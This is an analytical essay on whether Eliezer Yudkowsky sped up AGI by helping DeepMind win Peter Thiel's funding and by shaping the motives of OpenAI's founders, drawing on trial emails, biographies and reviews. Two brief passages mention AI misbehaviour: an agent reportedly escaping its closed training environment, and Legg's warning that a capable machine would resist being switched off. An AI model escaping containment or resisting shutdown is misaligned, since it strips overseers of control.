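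In November 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea and proposed a unit of measurement. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki suggested developers use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and lower scores are better. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

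Altman's defenders can fairly say that he is doing what he said he would do. He moved fast while AI was weak, and now that it is strong he wants everyone to slow down together. Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day, so the two companies that set the pace are at least asking for similar things. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, also reported that Anthropic was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks.

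But there is no agreement yet, and coordination, which Altman expected to be easier early on, has proved hard. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Alexander had asked much the same questions about the charter in 2023. OpenAI did pause its most advanced training in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, but the company complained of "a real competitive cost". If a company would lose too much by using its lead to slow down, much of the case for building that lead disappears.

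### What the prize depends on

The peace prize makes sense only if sooner is better, but Yudkowsky could have accelerated AGI even if sooner is worse. Soares and Alexander could accept all three of Altman's reasons for saying that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI and conclude that he had accidentally done terrible harm. Someone who finds the overhang argument convincing may still think that Yudkowsky's writing made no difference to when AGI arrives.

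If Yudkowsky drew people into the field and helped laboratories start early, he accelerated AGI without adding any chips, which is the kind of acceleration that Altman's overhang argument favours. His effect on coordination would look worse, because by Altman's account he helped both DeepMind and OpenAI get started, and OpenAI's arrival turned a field with one cautious leader into a race.

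## Did Yudkowsky help DeepMind get funded?

Yudkowsky did help, and Altman claimed only that he had "helped". In August 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first major investor. It is harder to judge how much the introduction mattered, because the founders had spent about a year trying to meet Thiel and might have reached him some other way.

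The two founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a new doctorate in neuroscience, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander whose 2008 thesis was *Machine Super Intelligence*. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), a Wired excerpt from Hagey's Altman biography *The Optimist*, gives Yudkowsky a central part in their story. Cade Metz had told much of it in *Genius Makers* (2021), where the founders go to a conference to reach Thiel. The newest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length and spoke to Thiel.

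### Legg and the talk at Webmind

In 2000 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Webmind, a start-up where the researcher Ben Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine. Legg worked there, and he later said that was when he began to take superintelligence seriously.

Legg had other ways into the subject. He was already working at one of the very few companies trying to build superintelligence, and Goertzel was an enthusiast who argued with Yudkowsky about how superhuman machines would treat people. Legg also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This is compatible with his recollection of Yudkowsky's talk, since the talk could have made him want to read about the subject. But these other influences suggest that he would probably have come to believe in superintelligence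 even if he had missed the talk.

Legg's belief mattered a great deal to DeepMind. In a podcast interview, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby said that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He may have meant the talk described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), which Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Legg's last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Mallaby remembers a forecast of superintelligence in 2030, so he may have had a different talk in mind.

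Legg also knew people Hassabis did not. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of the same history, Legg took Hassabis to the conference where that crowd met and introduced him to Yudkowsky. If the Webmind talk drew Legg into Yudkowsky's circle, it helped DeepMind ten years later.

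### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005. The following year he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the prospect of smarter-than-human machines. By 2010 Thiel had spent five years paying for work on a subject that most investors considered ridiculous. Mallaby reminded Ferriss that AI at the time could not even recognise a photograph of a cat.

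Hassabis and Legg chose Thiel for that reason. In *Far from being just a game*, his 2018 introduction to a book about chess-playing AI, Hassabis recalled that they had been trying since 2009 to meet a well-known Silicon Valley investor. They got an invitation to speak at an AI conference that he would attend, but only "after many requests". The investor was Thiel and the conference was the Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. The institute therefore controlled their invitation to an event where they could meet Thiel, whoever made the introduction afterwards.

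Hagey credits Yudkowsky with a profound effect on Thiel's early AI investments, but he may not have changed Thiel's mind about AI as deeply as that implies. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who shared Yudkowsky's view of what AGI would do to the world would probably not have lost interest because other people were starting to agree. Still, Thiel had to hear about the idea of AGI and take it seriously before he would bet on it, and Yudkowsky had been explaining it to him for years.

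### One minute in August 2010

Thiel often invited the Summit's speakers to his house. At the 2010 party, Yudkowsky led Legg and Hassabis over to him. Hassabis told The Sunday Times that he had "literally one minute" with Thiel and had spent months deciding how to use it, according to a news report copied onto the diagram-sharing site Coggle. He expected most of the hundreds of guests to be pitching something.

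He had read that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he talked about chess. He argued that the game owes its tension to the bishop and the knight, which move in completely different ways but are about equally valuable. Thiel was intrigued and invited the founders back the next day to make their full pitch. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) also mentions the party and the chess, following a report in The New York Times.

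The accounts give Yudkowsky very different amounts of space.

| Account | Yudkowsky's part | What won the money |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey | took the founders to Thiel, and had shaped Thiel's interest in AI beforehand | Thiel's existing interest in AI |
| Mallaby, as told by millicosm and to Ferriss | met Hassabis through Legg, then introduced both men to Thiel | the enthusiasm of Thiel's partner Luke Nosek |
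| Hassabis | none mentioned | a remark about chess and a full pitch the next day |

Hassabis didn't mention Yudkowsky, but this is weak evidence that Yudkowsky didn't help, because Hassabis was writing for chess readers and didn't name Thiel either. The accounts are consistent if Yudkowsky got the founders a minute of Thiel's attention, Hassabis used it to get a meeting, and Nosek secured the investment after that meeting.

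Nosek had worked with Thiel at PayPal and was looking for another founder like Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX he had persuaded Founders Fund to back heavily. Mallaby told Ferriss that the other partners, Thiel included, balked at a company based in London, so Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings. In this account, Thiel was interested but held back, while Nosek kept pushing for the deal. That takes some credit away from Yudkowsky, because the person who fought hardest for DeepMind seems to have been won over by Hassabis rather than by any argument about superintelligence.

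### From $2 million to Google

Thiel's investment is usually reported as $2.25 million. Mallaby put it at about $2 million, for half the company. A summary of his book by tianpan.co (2026) gives £1.4 million, which it converts to roughly $1.85 million. These figures probably all refer to the same investment. A pound was worth about $1.60 in late 2010, so £1.4 million was about $2.24 million, and the blogger seems to have used a recent exchange rate.

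The founders had at least one possible backer besides Thiel. Mallaby writes that the closest Hassabis had come to finding a backer before then was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as "finding God's algorithm". *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, the Spectator's review of the book, attributes that phrase to one of DeepMind's early investors, so Gammon evidently invested too. None of these accounts connects him with Yudkowsky. His involvement shows that someone outside the Summit crowd would fund AGI research in 2010, though perhaps not with enough money to hire a team.

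Later rounds were bigger, and Yudkowsky had less to do with them. Founders Fund's partners began asking what DeepMind's product would be, which exasperated Hassabis, who expected AGI to transform every product. The firm had promised to lead the third round, series C, but backed out of that role at the last minute and contributed a smaller share. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested in the second and third rounds. In a discussion titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first round and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

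Musk also bought a small stake. He then boasted about DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and millicosm and the LessWrong reviewer both think this helped draw Google's attention to the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

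The sale to Google did more than the first round to fund DeepMind's ambitious research. Mallaby estimated that Google put close to $10 billion into the laboratory over the following decade, nearly 5,000 times what Founders Fund had paid in 2010. Yudkowsky is connected to that money through Thiel, Musk and Page, but each step owed less to him than the one before, and Google had its own reasons to buy. In 2012 AlexNet, a program from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, had beaten every earlier method at recognising objects in photographs, and large technology companies were competing for the few people who could do such work. DeepMind had also taught a single program to play several Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Google would very probably have noticed the company without Musk.

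### DeepMind without Yudkowsky

If Yudkowsky had stayed home on the night of the party, Legg and Hassabis would almost certainly still have found a way to talk to Thiel. They were already speakers at the Summit, Thiel had opened his house to the speakers, and Hassabis had been rehearsing his chess remark for months. Legg also knew other people in the Summit's circle who could have introduced them. The introduction itself probably made very little difference.

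If there had been no Summit and Thiel had never taken an interest in AI, the founders would have lost the investor they most wanted and the event where they could reach him. They might have started with Gammon's money and a much smaller team, or stayed in universities, though Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had founded a company because he couldn't build AGI at a university. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was 17, and he would surely have kept trying.

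By 2013, however, AlexNet had made investors far more willing to fund AI. So DeepMind needed an unusual backer like Thiel for only two or three years, and his absence would probably have done no more than delay its start. That limits Yudkowsky's contribution, but a short delay can do lasting damage to a company that depends on a head start. DeepMind had about 50 researchers by 2013, according to tianpan.co, and it had recruited many of them while few rivals wanted them. If DeepMind had been founded in 2013, it would have been bidding against Google and Facebook for the same people, and it might never have become a leading laboratory.

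How much credit Yudkowsky deserves for this depends on whether Thiel would have come to AI without him. Thiel was drawn to unfashionable ideas about the future, and in 2005 Kurzweil was a far more famous promoter of the singularity than Yudkowsky. Kurzweil and Thiel might have started a similar conference without him. But Kurzweil mostly offered books and forecasts, while Yudkowsky had an institute that needed a patron, which gave Thiel a reason to stay involved year after year. The Summit and Thiel's patronage are therefore the strongest support for Altman's claim about DeepMind, and they would have been much harder for someone else to provide than an introduction at a party.

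### Enthusiasm and warnings

Yudkowsky's early influence on Legg came when Yudkowsky was eager to see superintelligence built, so Altman's remark is weak evidence that warnings speed AI up.

No known record gives the month of the Webmind talk. Goertzel wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) that the company closed on 2 April 2001, so the talk can't have been later. If Yudkowsky spoke early in 2000, Legg probably heard almost nothing but enthusiasm.

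If Yudkowsky spoke in the autumn, Legg may have heard about the dangers as well. In a mailing-list message of 24 October, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he had been trading comments with Goertzel on "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that would reliably treat people well. He hoped to convince Goertzel that an AI might become superhuman very quickly, or at least that it made sense to design for that case. That season he also spoke at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled that his talk had touched on Friendly AI. Minsky, a founder of AI research, then gave the example of a machine that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem.

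The argument with Goertzel continued that winter. In emails from January 2001, which he posted in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel accepted that AIs would probably lack human aggression but expected them to lose interest in people over many generations. Friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". This didn't seem to trouble him much, since he cared most about intelligence and compassion, which he thought could flourish in other forms of life. Anyone working at Webmind that winter could have picked up both the excitement and the worry.

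Yudkowsky's views on building AI changed gradually. The first full version of *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2001), published on 15 June 2001, was a book-length treatment of how to make an AI safe, but he still intended for someone to build one. Goertzel contributed a line of praise for it. Yudkowsky began asking the world to stop only some two decades later. Even if the Webmind talk took place on the latest possible date, Legg heard from someone who thought superintelligence was possible and wanted to help create it.

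Legg also took the danger seriously. tianpan.co reports that his thesis ended by warning that a capable machine would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, and that in a 2011 interview he called AI his "number one risk for this century". Between the two, he co-founded a company to build AGI, where he later led the safety research. Mallaby described him smiling and almost giggling in 2009 as he told his audience that the machines might escape human control. The danger seems to have made the subject more important to him without putting him off it.

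Someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway and will be dangerous in careless hands can reasonably decide to build it first, and carefully. So a warning that treats AGI as inevitable can lead people to build it. Legg's career is some evidence of this, but not much evidence about the effect of Yudkowsky's later message that nobody should build AGI.

Thiel's case is mixed. When he started giving money to Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, Yudkowsky was already warning that a superintelligence would not be kind by default, but the institute also hoped to design a kind one, so either the danger or the ambition could have attracted a donor. The introduction in 2010 had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's views on extinction, and any well-connected organiser of a conference on the future could have made it.

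Tallinn is the clearest example of the warnings themselves leading someone to fund DeepMind. He came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, after Yudkowsky had turned to the risks, and he has said he invested in AI companies partly to have a say in their safety. But he invested after the first round and held about 1% of the company, which someone else would probably have bought.

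## Was he critical in the decision to start OpenAI?

Altman's claim about OpenAI was bolder than his claim about DeepMind, and this time he was describing events he had taken part in. But "critical" is ambiguous. It could mean that Yudkowsky took part in the decision himself, by advising the founders or sitting in on their meetings. It could mean that his ideas persuaded them that AGI was important and dangerous enough to need a new laboratory. Or it could mean that OpenAI would not exist without him. This last meaning depends on whether the founders would have gone ahead anyway, not just on how much he influenced them, since even a small influence can tip a close decision.

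Hagey reports that Yudkowsky had no personal involvement in OpenAI's founding, and in December 2022 he couldn't remember ever having met Altman. The founders don't seem to have wanted him in the project either. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That October, Altman suggested a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" to any dangerous release, with himself and Musk as its first members and room for three more. Yudkowsky was the obvious outside candidate, but there is no sign that anyone proposed him. He was appalled when OpenAI launched that December.

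### Emails and testimony

Most of what the public knows about the founders' motives comes from a lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. So no court has decided whose account of OpenAI's origins is right.

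The Verge's summaries of the exhibits, which run to 1 May, never mention Yudkowsky. This is only weak evidence against Altman's claim, because the lawyers were arguing about money and control, and SecurityWeek reported that the judge warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Neither side had anything to gain by crediting an outsider. Musk wanted the jury to see him as the man who had made OpenAI possible, while Altman wanted them to see Musk as a co-founder who had lost a fight for control. The emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony, because their writers were trying to start a laboratory and weren't thinking about a jury.

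### Altman

In February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI might work and, if it did, would be the biggest development in technology ever. The post was mostly hopeful and did not discuss extinction. Hagey also describes Altman discussing DeepMind with Thiel, who had been funding Yudkowsky's work for years. A year later, Altman was warning that machines might wipe people out.

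Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Altman praised highly in 2015, came out between the two, so Bostrom has the best documented claim to have changed Altman's mind. A commenter on LessWrong says that Altman and Musk both met Bostrom in 2015. Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit, because the book devotes a section to his scheme of coherent extrapolated volition. But Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, before Yudkowsky had an institute, and would very likely have written some version of the book without him.

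Altman's acknowledgements link him to Yudkowsky's circle, as he was testing his ideas on people who had spent years working for Yudkowsky or arguing with him. Besides Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, he thanked Holden Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong in 2012, and he singled out Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. He also thanked Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, the payments company where Brockman worked.

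Altman took the idea to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, which appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of the founders' correspondence. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could "stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

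The best evidence in the correspondence that Yudkowsky's ideas mattered to OpenAI is that Altman started by asking whether humanity could be stopped from building AI, though he didn't name Yudkowsky. Someone who saw AI only as a good business would not start with that question. It makes sense only for a person who suspects that stopping might be wise, and few people in 2015 suspected that unless they had come across the arguments of Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

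Altman drew his own conclusion, going from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it first", whereas Yudkowsky thought a second laboratory would make things worse. But in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky had hoped that careful people would build a superintelligence before careless ones did. Altman could have found that plan in Yudkowsky's older writings as easily as the warning.

Altman's motives are hard to judge from a few emails, since even two co-founders who had worked with him for nearly two years seemed unsure what drove him. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

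At the trial Altman described himself as a "nerdy kid" who liked science fiction and spent a lot of time on the family computer. His lawyer then jumped to 2015, so he never had to explain how he came to care about AGI. Altman's statement that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested is the only direct evidence that Yudkowsky influenced him in this way.

### Musk

Musk was more important to starting OpenAI than anyone except Altman. He gave it about $38 million, and his name helped attract researchers. So if Yudkowsky persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, he may have been critical to the decision even without influencing Altman.

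Huet reported in Bloomberg that Yudkowsky had helped to convince Musk of the danger of AI, while Hagey credits Demis Hassabis, who made the case to Musk over lunch. The two accounts are compatible, because Huet wrote only that Yudkowsky "helped". But Hagey describes a particular conversation, whereas Huet mentioned Yudkowsky's part in passing.

Musk gave a different account in court. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Page, Google's co-founder, meant someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News) gives a fuller version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived.

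Even if that is exactly what happened, Page can't have given Musk his fear of AI, because Musk was already afraid when he asked the question. Page made him distrust Google. Yudkowsky and Hassabis are both plausible sources of the fear.

Musk placed his argument with Page in 2015, but a commenter on the LessWrong compilation pointed out that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk was worried about extinction before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book can't have started his concern. The earlier date would also weaken Musk's story about Page, since he would have waited two years to act on the insult. Another commenter doubted that the quarrel was essential. He argued that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing available and believe they can do it better than others, so Musk would probably have found some other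 fault with his competitors.

Musk's fear seems to have been sincere. In a November 2015 email summarised by The Verge, he told Altman that he would take time away from his other companies for the laboratory. He wrote that if he truly thought AI might soon threaten humanity's survival, "then action should follow belief." But his fear probably had several causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, he would still have had lunch with Hassabis if Yudkowsky had never written anything.

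Altman has given Musk the same kind of credit that he gave Yudkowsky. In February 2023, the month of his remark about Yudkowsky, he texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the message, in which Altman also called Musk his hero and complained that Musk's public attacks hurt. In court three years later, he called Musk a "critical contributor" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

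These statements don't contradict what Altman wrote about Yudkowsky, since a company can need both a donor and an idea to start. But they suggest that he was generous with such credit that month. His text to Musk is easier to believe than his claim about Yudkowsky, because anyone can trace Musk's financial contributions, while Altman has never explained what Yudkowsky contributed.

### Brockman and Sutskever

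Yudkowsky's influence on Brockman is the easiest to establish. At Stripe, Brockman ran a weekly reading group on articles from LessWrong, Yudkowsky's site. This shows that he took Yudkowsky seriously as a thinker, but not that Yudkowsky made him want to start an AI laboratory. The articles are mostly about how to reason, and a person could read them for months without deciding to build AGI.

In his early emails, Brockman seems to think of AGI as a matter for all of humanity. In November 2015 he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He could also have got that outlook from Bostrom or Altman, but he had been reading LessWrong before he had any reason to impress Musk.

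Brockman also recruited Sutskever from Google. Without him, the new laboratory would have had far less standing among researchers. According to Local News Matters' report on the trial, Brockman said that Sutskever would agree to leave and then waver. Brockman got Sutskever's final yes by text message as the deadline for announcing OpenAI approached. Musk claimed that he played the central role in recruiting Sutskever, and testified that Page never spoke to him again afterwards. No one has connected Sutskever's decision with Yudkowsky. Sutskever had trained under Geoffrey Hinton and helped to build AlexNet, so he didn't need Yudkowsky to convince him that neural networks were going to matter.

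If Brockman's account is right, OpenAI nearly launched without its best scientist. A project that fragile could have failed if any one of several people had been missing, so even a small influence from Yudkowsky might have been decisive. But the same fragility makes it much harder to show that his influence was decisive, because many other small influences would have mattered too.

### Keeping AGI away from Google

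The founders usually give a simpler reason for starting OpenAI, which is that they didn't want Google to control AGI. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman told the court that they started OpenAI partly because AGI should not be "under the control of any one person".

They were saying the same thing in 2015. Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", which he thought would suggest the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In another early email, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he worried about DeepMind winning with "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they worried that Musk might become the dictator.

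Musk's later behaviour fits this explanation. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an email from that November in which Musk explained that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as an "effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would try through Tesla instead. A person whose main aim was to make AI safe might have stayed with a smaller laboratory and steered it. Altman gave a different account, testifying that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after the others refused him control. In both accounts, Musk was thinking mainly about who would own AGI.

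The founders' wish to beat Google depended partly on ideas that Yudkowsky had helped to spread. Google already dominated internet search in 2015, and nobody proposed a Manhattan Project for search. The founders used words like "dictatorship" because they believed that whoever built AGI first might gain power over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued for years that the first superintelligence could decide the future, though science fiction had been spreading a cruder version of this idea for much longer.

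But Yudkowsky's main fear was different from that of OpenAI's founders. He expected that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, however good its owners' intentions. Sharing AGI widely protects people against a tyrant but does nothing about a machine that its makers can't control, and it may put that machine in the hands of the least careful people. The founders designed OpenAI mainly to guard against a tyrant, and their founding plan called for "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

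Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, attacked this weakness within weeks of the launch. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and was "actually very dangerous", and linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, then Scott Alexander's blog. Alexander had become prominent on LessWrong, so Hassabis was using an argument from Yudkowsky's community against OpenAI. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and Sutskever, and agreed when Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime.

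The founders quickly accepted much of the objection in private. If they had started from Yudkowsky's view of the problem, they would probably have dealt with it before launching a laboratory called OpenAI. They had considered safety, though. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Yudkowsky's ideas seem to have contributed to the founders' alarm but to have had very little influence on their plan.

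### The route through DeepMind

If the founders acted mainly out of fear of Google, Yudkowsky may still have been critical to OpenAI without persuading any of them. He helped DeepMind find its first major investor, Google bought DeepMind, and on this account the founders started OpenAI in response.

Yudkowsky was necessary to OpenAI by this route only if three things are true. Thiel would not have backed DeepMind without Yudkowsky's influence, DeepMind would not have become part of Google by 2015 without Thiel, and Google would not have alarmed Musk and Altman enough to make them start a rival without DeepMind. If the chances of these are 50%, 60% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, there is a 12% chance that he was necessary in this way. These figures are invented, but even a generous 70% for each gives only about 34%.

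The last step is the most doubtful. Even without DeepMind, Google would have been the richest and strongest company in AI, having hired Hinton and Sutskever in 2013. Musk's quarrel was with Page, who would have held the same opinions if he had never bought DeepMind. But Musk's emails mention Hassabis often. In December 2018 he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", and Hassabis had warned him about AI over lunch. Without DeepMind, Musk would have had neither that warning nor Hassabis to fear, so 40% may be too low.

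The link through DeepMind does little to support Altman's claim. He listed DeepMind and OpenAI as separate reasons, so if Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI only because of DeepMind, Altman counted the same contribution twice. It would also be odd to call someone critical to a decision because he helped fund the competitor that provoked it. Altman more likely meant that Yudkowsky's writing influenced the founders' thinking, and the evidence for that is better.

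### Recruits

Yudkowsky could also have helped OpenAI by supplying recruits. Recruitment was the founders' most urgent problem in December 2015. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the press release was "to attract top talent", and admitted in his draft that OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project.

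OpenAI was asking researchers to accept less money for its mission. People who had spent years reading that AGI would decide humanity's future were more likely to say yes, and many of them had read it in Yudkowsky's work. The best evidence that such people exist is Roose's report of AI company employees who trace their careers to Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Yudkowsky finished it in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI launched. It says little about AI, but it led many readers to LessWrong, where they found a great deal about the subject.

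Roose has met these readers, but he doesn't say how many there are. He was writing in 2025 about several companies, so his remark doesn't show how many of the readers were at OpenAI when it started. He also spends much of his time reporting on this community, and people who have never heard of Yudkowsky have no reason to bring him up, so he would hear the same stories whether the readers made up 2% of the industry or 20%.

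A few committed readers of Yudkowsky could have mattered early on. OpenAI's tax returns, which were trial exhibits, list 52 employees for 2016 and 99 for 2017. Five such readers would have been almost a tenth of the staff in 2016, and a researcher who joined then had much more influence on the company than one who joins now.

To measure the effect, someone would have to ask the early employees what drew them to OpenAI and what they would have done otherwise. A programmer who would have gone to Google helped OpenAI but made little difference to when AGI arrives, while one who would have stayed in finance or physics added to the number of people building it. Some of Yudkowsky's readers went to OpenAI to work on safety, and they could have either sped up or slowed progress.

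## How Yudkowsky and other risk writers answered

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Altman's post at the time. A month later he told Bloomberg that he couldn't know whether Altman was trolling him, a comment on the tone rather than the claim. He had plenty of chances to say more that year during what TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) called "something of a media blitz", which included a TED talk and a podcast hosted by the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw. The profile contained no answer to Altman's remark.

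Yudkowsky answered in print two and a half years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). He and Soares wrote that MIRI had "some downstream effects that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". As examples, they noted that MIRI had introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised, and that Altman "once claimed" Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

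They present the introduction as a fact and, by writing "we", attribute it to the whole institute. They report Altman's claim about OpenAI without accepting it, and add in a footnote that, if it is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was "a terrible, terrible idea". They therefore touch on all three of Altman's reasons, but don't address his conclusion that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI or mention the peace prize. They also don't explain which effect they regret and which leaves them ambivalent. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes them as quoting Altman "with a tone of regret", which is firmer than anything they wrote.

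The footnote is a weak defence. By the time Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI, the founders who had read him had already absorbed the idea that AGI was possible and would determine the future. His objection shows he didn't want them to start a laboratory, but Altman never suggested that he did.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better defence in the next paragraph, where they write that MIRI's warnings were the ones "you needed to dismiss" if you wanted to build truly intelligent AI. On this account, the founders went ahead in spite of MIRI. This doesn't fit Altman, Legg or Musk, who shared much of Yudkowsky's fear before they started their laboratories but rejected the advice that came with his warnings, though it may be true of many others in the industry. The book comes closer to describing this pattern when it discusses newer founders who thought the main danger was that the wrong people might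 "have" a superintelligence, and who didn't discuss the possibility that nobody would control it.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers think he has confessed to much more than he did under his own name in the 2025 book. One wrote online that "by his own admission" he had mainly got people interested in AI, helped both laboratories come into existence and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. Another reader vaguely remembered something similar, but could only point to a tweet to the effect that everyone had been getting along until Musk ruined it.

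### Blaming Musk

The half-remembered tweet was probably one that Yudkowsky posted in 2021, during an argument about the social status of billionaires. He said that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that Musk had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI. He added that the net impact of the lives of everyone involved in the launch was their contribution to this harm, "plus a rounding error".

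If Altman is right about OpenAI's origins, Yudkowsky has to apply that standard at least partly to himself. A writer on a forum for effective altruists made this point more than a year before Altman's post, arguing that if OpenAI's launch was as harmful as Yudkowsky believed, the harm from playing even a small part in making AI safety a popular cause would outweigh any good the movement had done. That follows only if the cause's popularity contributed to the launch, but the founders' emails suggest that it did, at least a little.

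Yudkowsky's grief about OpenAI goes back to its founding. He told an interviewer, "I did my crying in 2015," according to a commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research. On Bankless, in an account that *Open AI Dangerous Technology* reprints, he recalled thinking on the night of the founding, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." He saw the founding as humanity's choice, and in that account he didn't mention any part he might have played in it.

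Yudkowsky's complaint about Musk depends on there being some cooperation to wreck. LessWrong readers debated this in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, where defenders of the charge gave three examples of damage. They said there were now two leading laboratories to coordinate instead of one. They also said OpenAI had spread the belief that researchers should share their work with everyone, which would make it harder for a laboratory to keep a dangerous discovery to itself. They added that OpenAI had published its findings on improving language models by making them bigger, which attracted competitors and investors.

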